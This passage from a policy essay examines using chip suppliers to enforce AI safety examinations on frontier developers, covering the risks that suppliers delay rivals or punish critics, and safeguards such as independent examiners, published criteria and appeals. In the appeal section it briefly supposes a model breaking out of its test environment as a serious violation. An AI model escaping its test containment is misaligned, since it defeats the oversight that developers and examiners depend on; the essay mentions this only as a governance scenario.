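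Suppliers also lose less from a freeze, because they can rent the new chips to someone else and keep collecting rent on the existing ones. That makes the penalty more credible. But if a contract made Anthropic keep paying for chips that a supplier was withholding, the supplier could collect rent on them twice and would profit from finding a violation. An independent party could hold the developer's payments until the dispute was over, and the contract could require the supplier to return them for any period when someone else rented the chips.

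Many contracts with frontier developers would need new terms, because a failed safety examination might not be a serious enough breach to let a supplier stop delivery.

### Use against rivals and critics

A company that controls a competitor's compute can hurt it without openly refusing to supply it. It can deliver chips late, offer the newest ones to others first, or raise the price. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that cloud companies may put their own needs first, or those of "competitors in which they have invested". It adds that conflicts with its partners could "adversely affect our access to compute", according to Reuters. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry when she chaired the agency, told Axios that the cloud companies' stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that worried regulators. Neither Anthropic nor Khan is quoted as accusing a cloud company of cutting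 off chips to help its own models.

A supplier could cite safety as a respectable reason to delay a competitor's chips. Google, for example, could say it was delaying Anthropic's chips until a safety question was settled, while its own Gemini models gained customers.

Critics of a government also risk losing service. In December 2010, Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks, which was publishing secret US diplomatic cables, after Senator Joe Lieberman's office asked about it. Amazon denied that the inquiry was the reason and said WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal then stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks. No court had ruled on whether WikiLeaks had broken the law. WikiLeaks found other hosts within days, but a frontier developer could not replace 100,000 chips so quickly.

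#### Independent examiners

An independent examiner is a strong protection against an invented safety failure, provided that suppliers don't choose or control the examiner.

A certificate does much less about chips that arrive late. It may allow Google to serve Anthropic, but it doesn't oblige Google to serve Anthropic before Google DeepMind. To detect this kind of delay, the examiner or a regulator would need to see how suppliers allocate scarce chips, including to their own laboratories. If Google DeepMind's orders took two weeks and Anthropic's took three months, Google should have to explain the difference. It might have a good reason, such as an earlier order or a different type of chip.

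#### Published criteria

Published criteria would make it harder to invent a violation afterwards, and would let developers learn the requirements before spending billions of dollars on a model. But a public rule can still favour the companies that helped write it. For example, a rule that developers must keep their models only in data centres owned by their own corporate group might look like a security measure, but Google DeepMind would meet it easily and OpenAI and Anthropic would not meet it at all.

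The criteria would also need to leave the examiner some discretion, because new models can have dangerous abilities that no existing test covers. The examiner could use that discretion unfairly. Publishing the results for every developer would help outsiders notice, but there are too few frontier developers for the results alone to be strong evidence of bias. If the examiner failed two independent developers and passed two that belong to suppliers, outsiders would need to read its reasons to judge whether it was biased or the first two had worse safety practices.

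#### Appeal

An appeal can correct a mistake, but the delay would still set the developer back, which may be all a rival wants. If a developer got no new chips during a 60-day appeal, and its compute would otherwise have doubled every seven and a half months, it would end the appeal with about 17% less compute than planned, even if it won.

The alternative is to keep delivering chips until the appeal ends, which gives a reckless developer two more months to grow. The choice should depend on what the examiners found. Deliveries could continue during an appeal over a late incident report, but probably not if a model had broken out of its test environment. If deliveries stopped and the finding turned out to be wrong, the developer might deserve compensation. A supplier that followed the examiners' decision in good faith shouldn't have to pay it, because that prospect would give the supplier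 another reason never to refuse a customer.

If the president wanted suppliers to refuse a developer that had criticised the government, an appeal to officials whom the president could dismiss would offer the developer little protection. The developer would need a judge who could see the examiner's evidence and order suppliers to resume deliveries.
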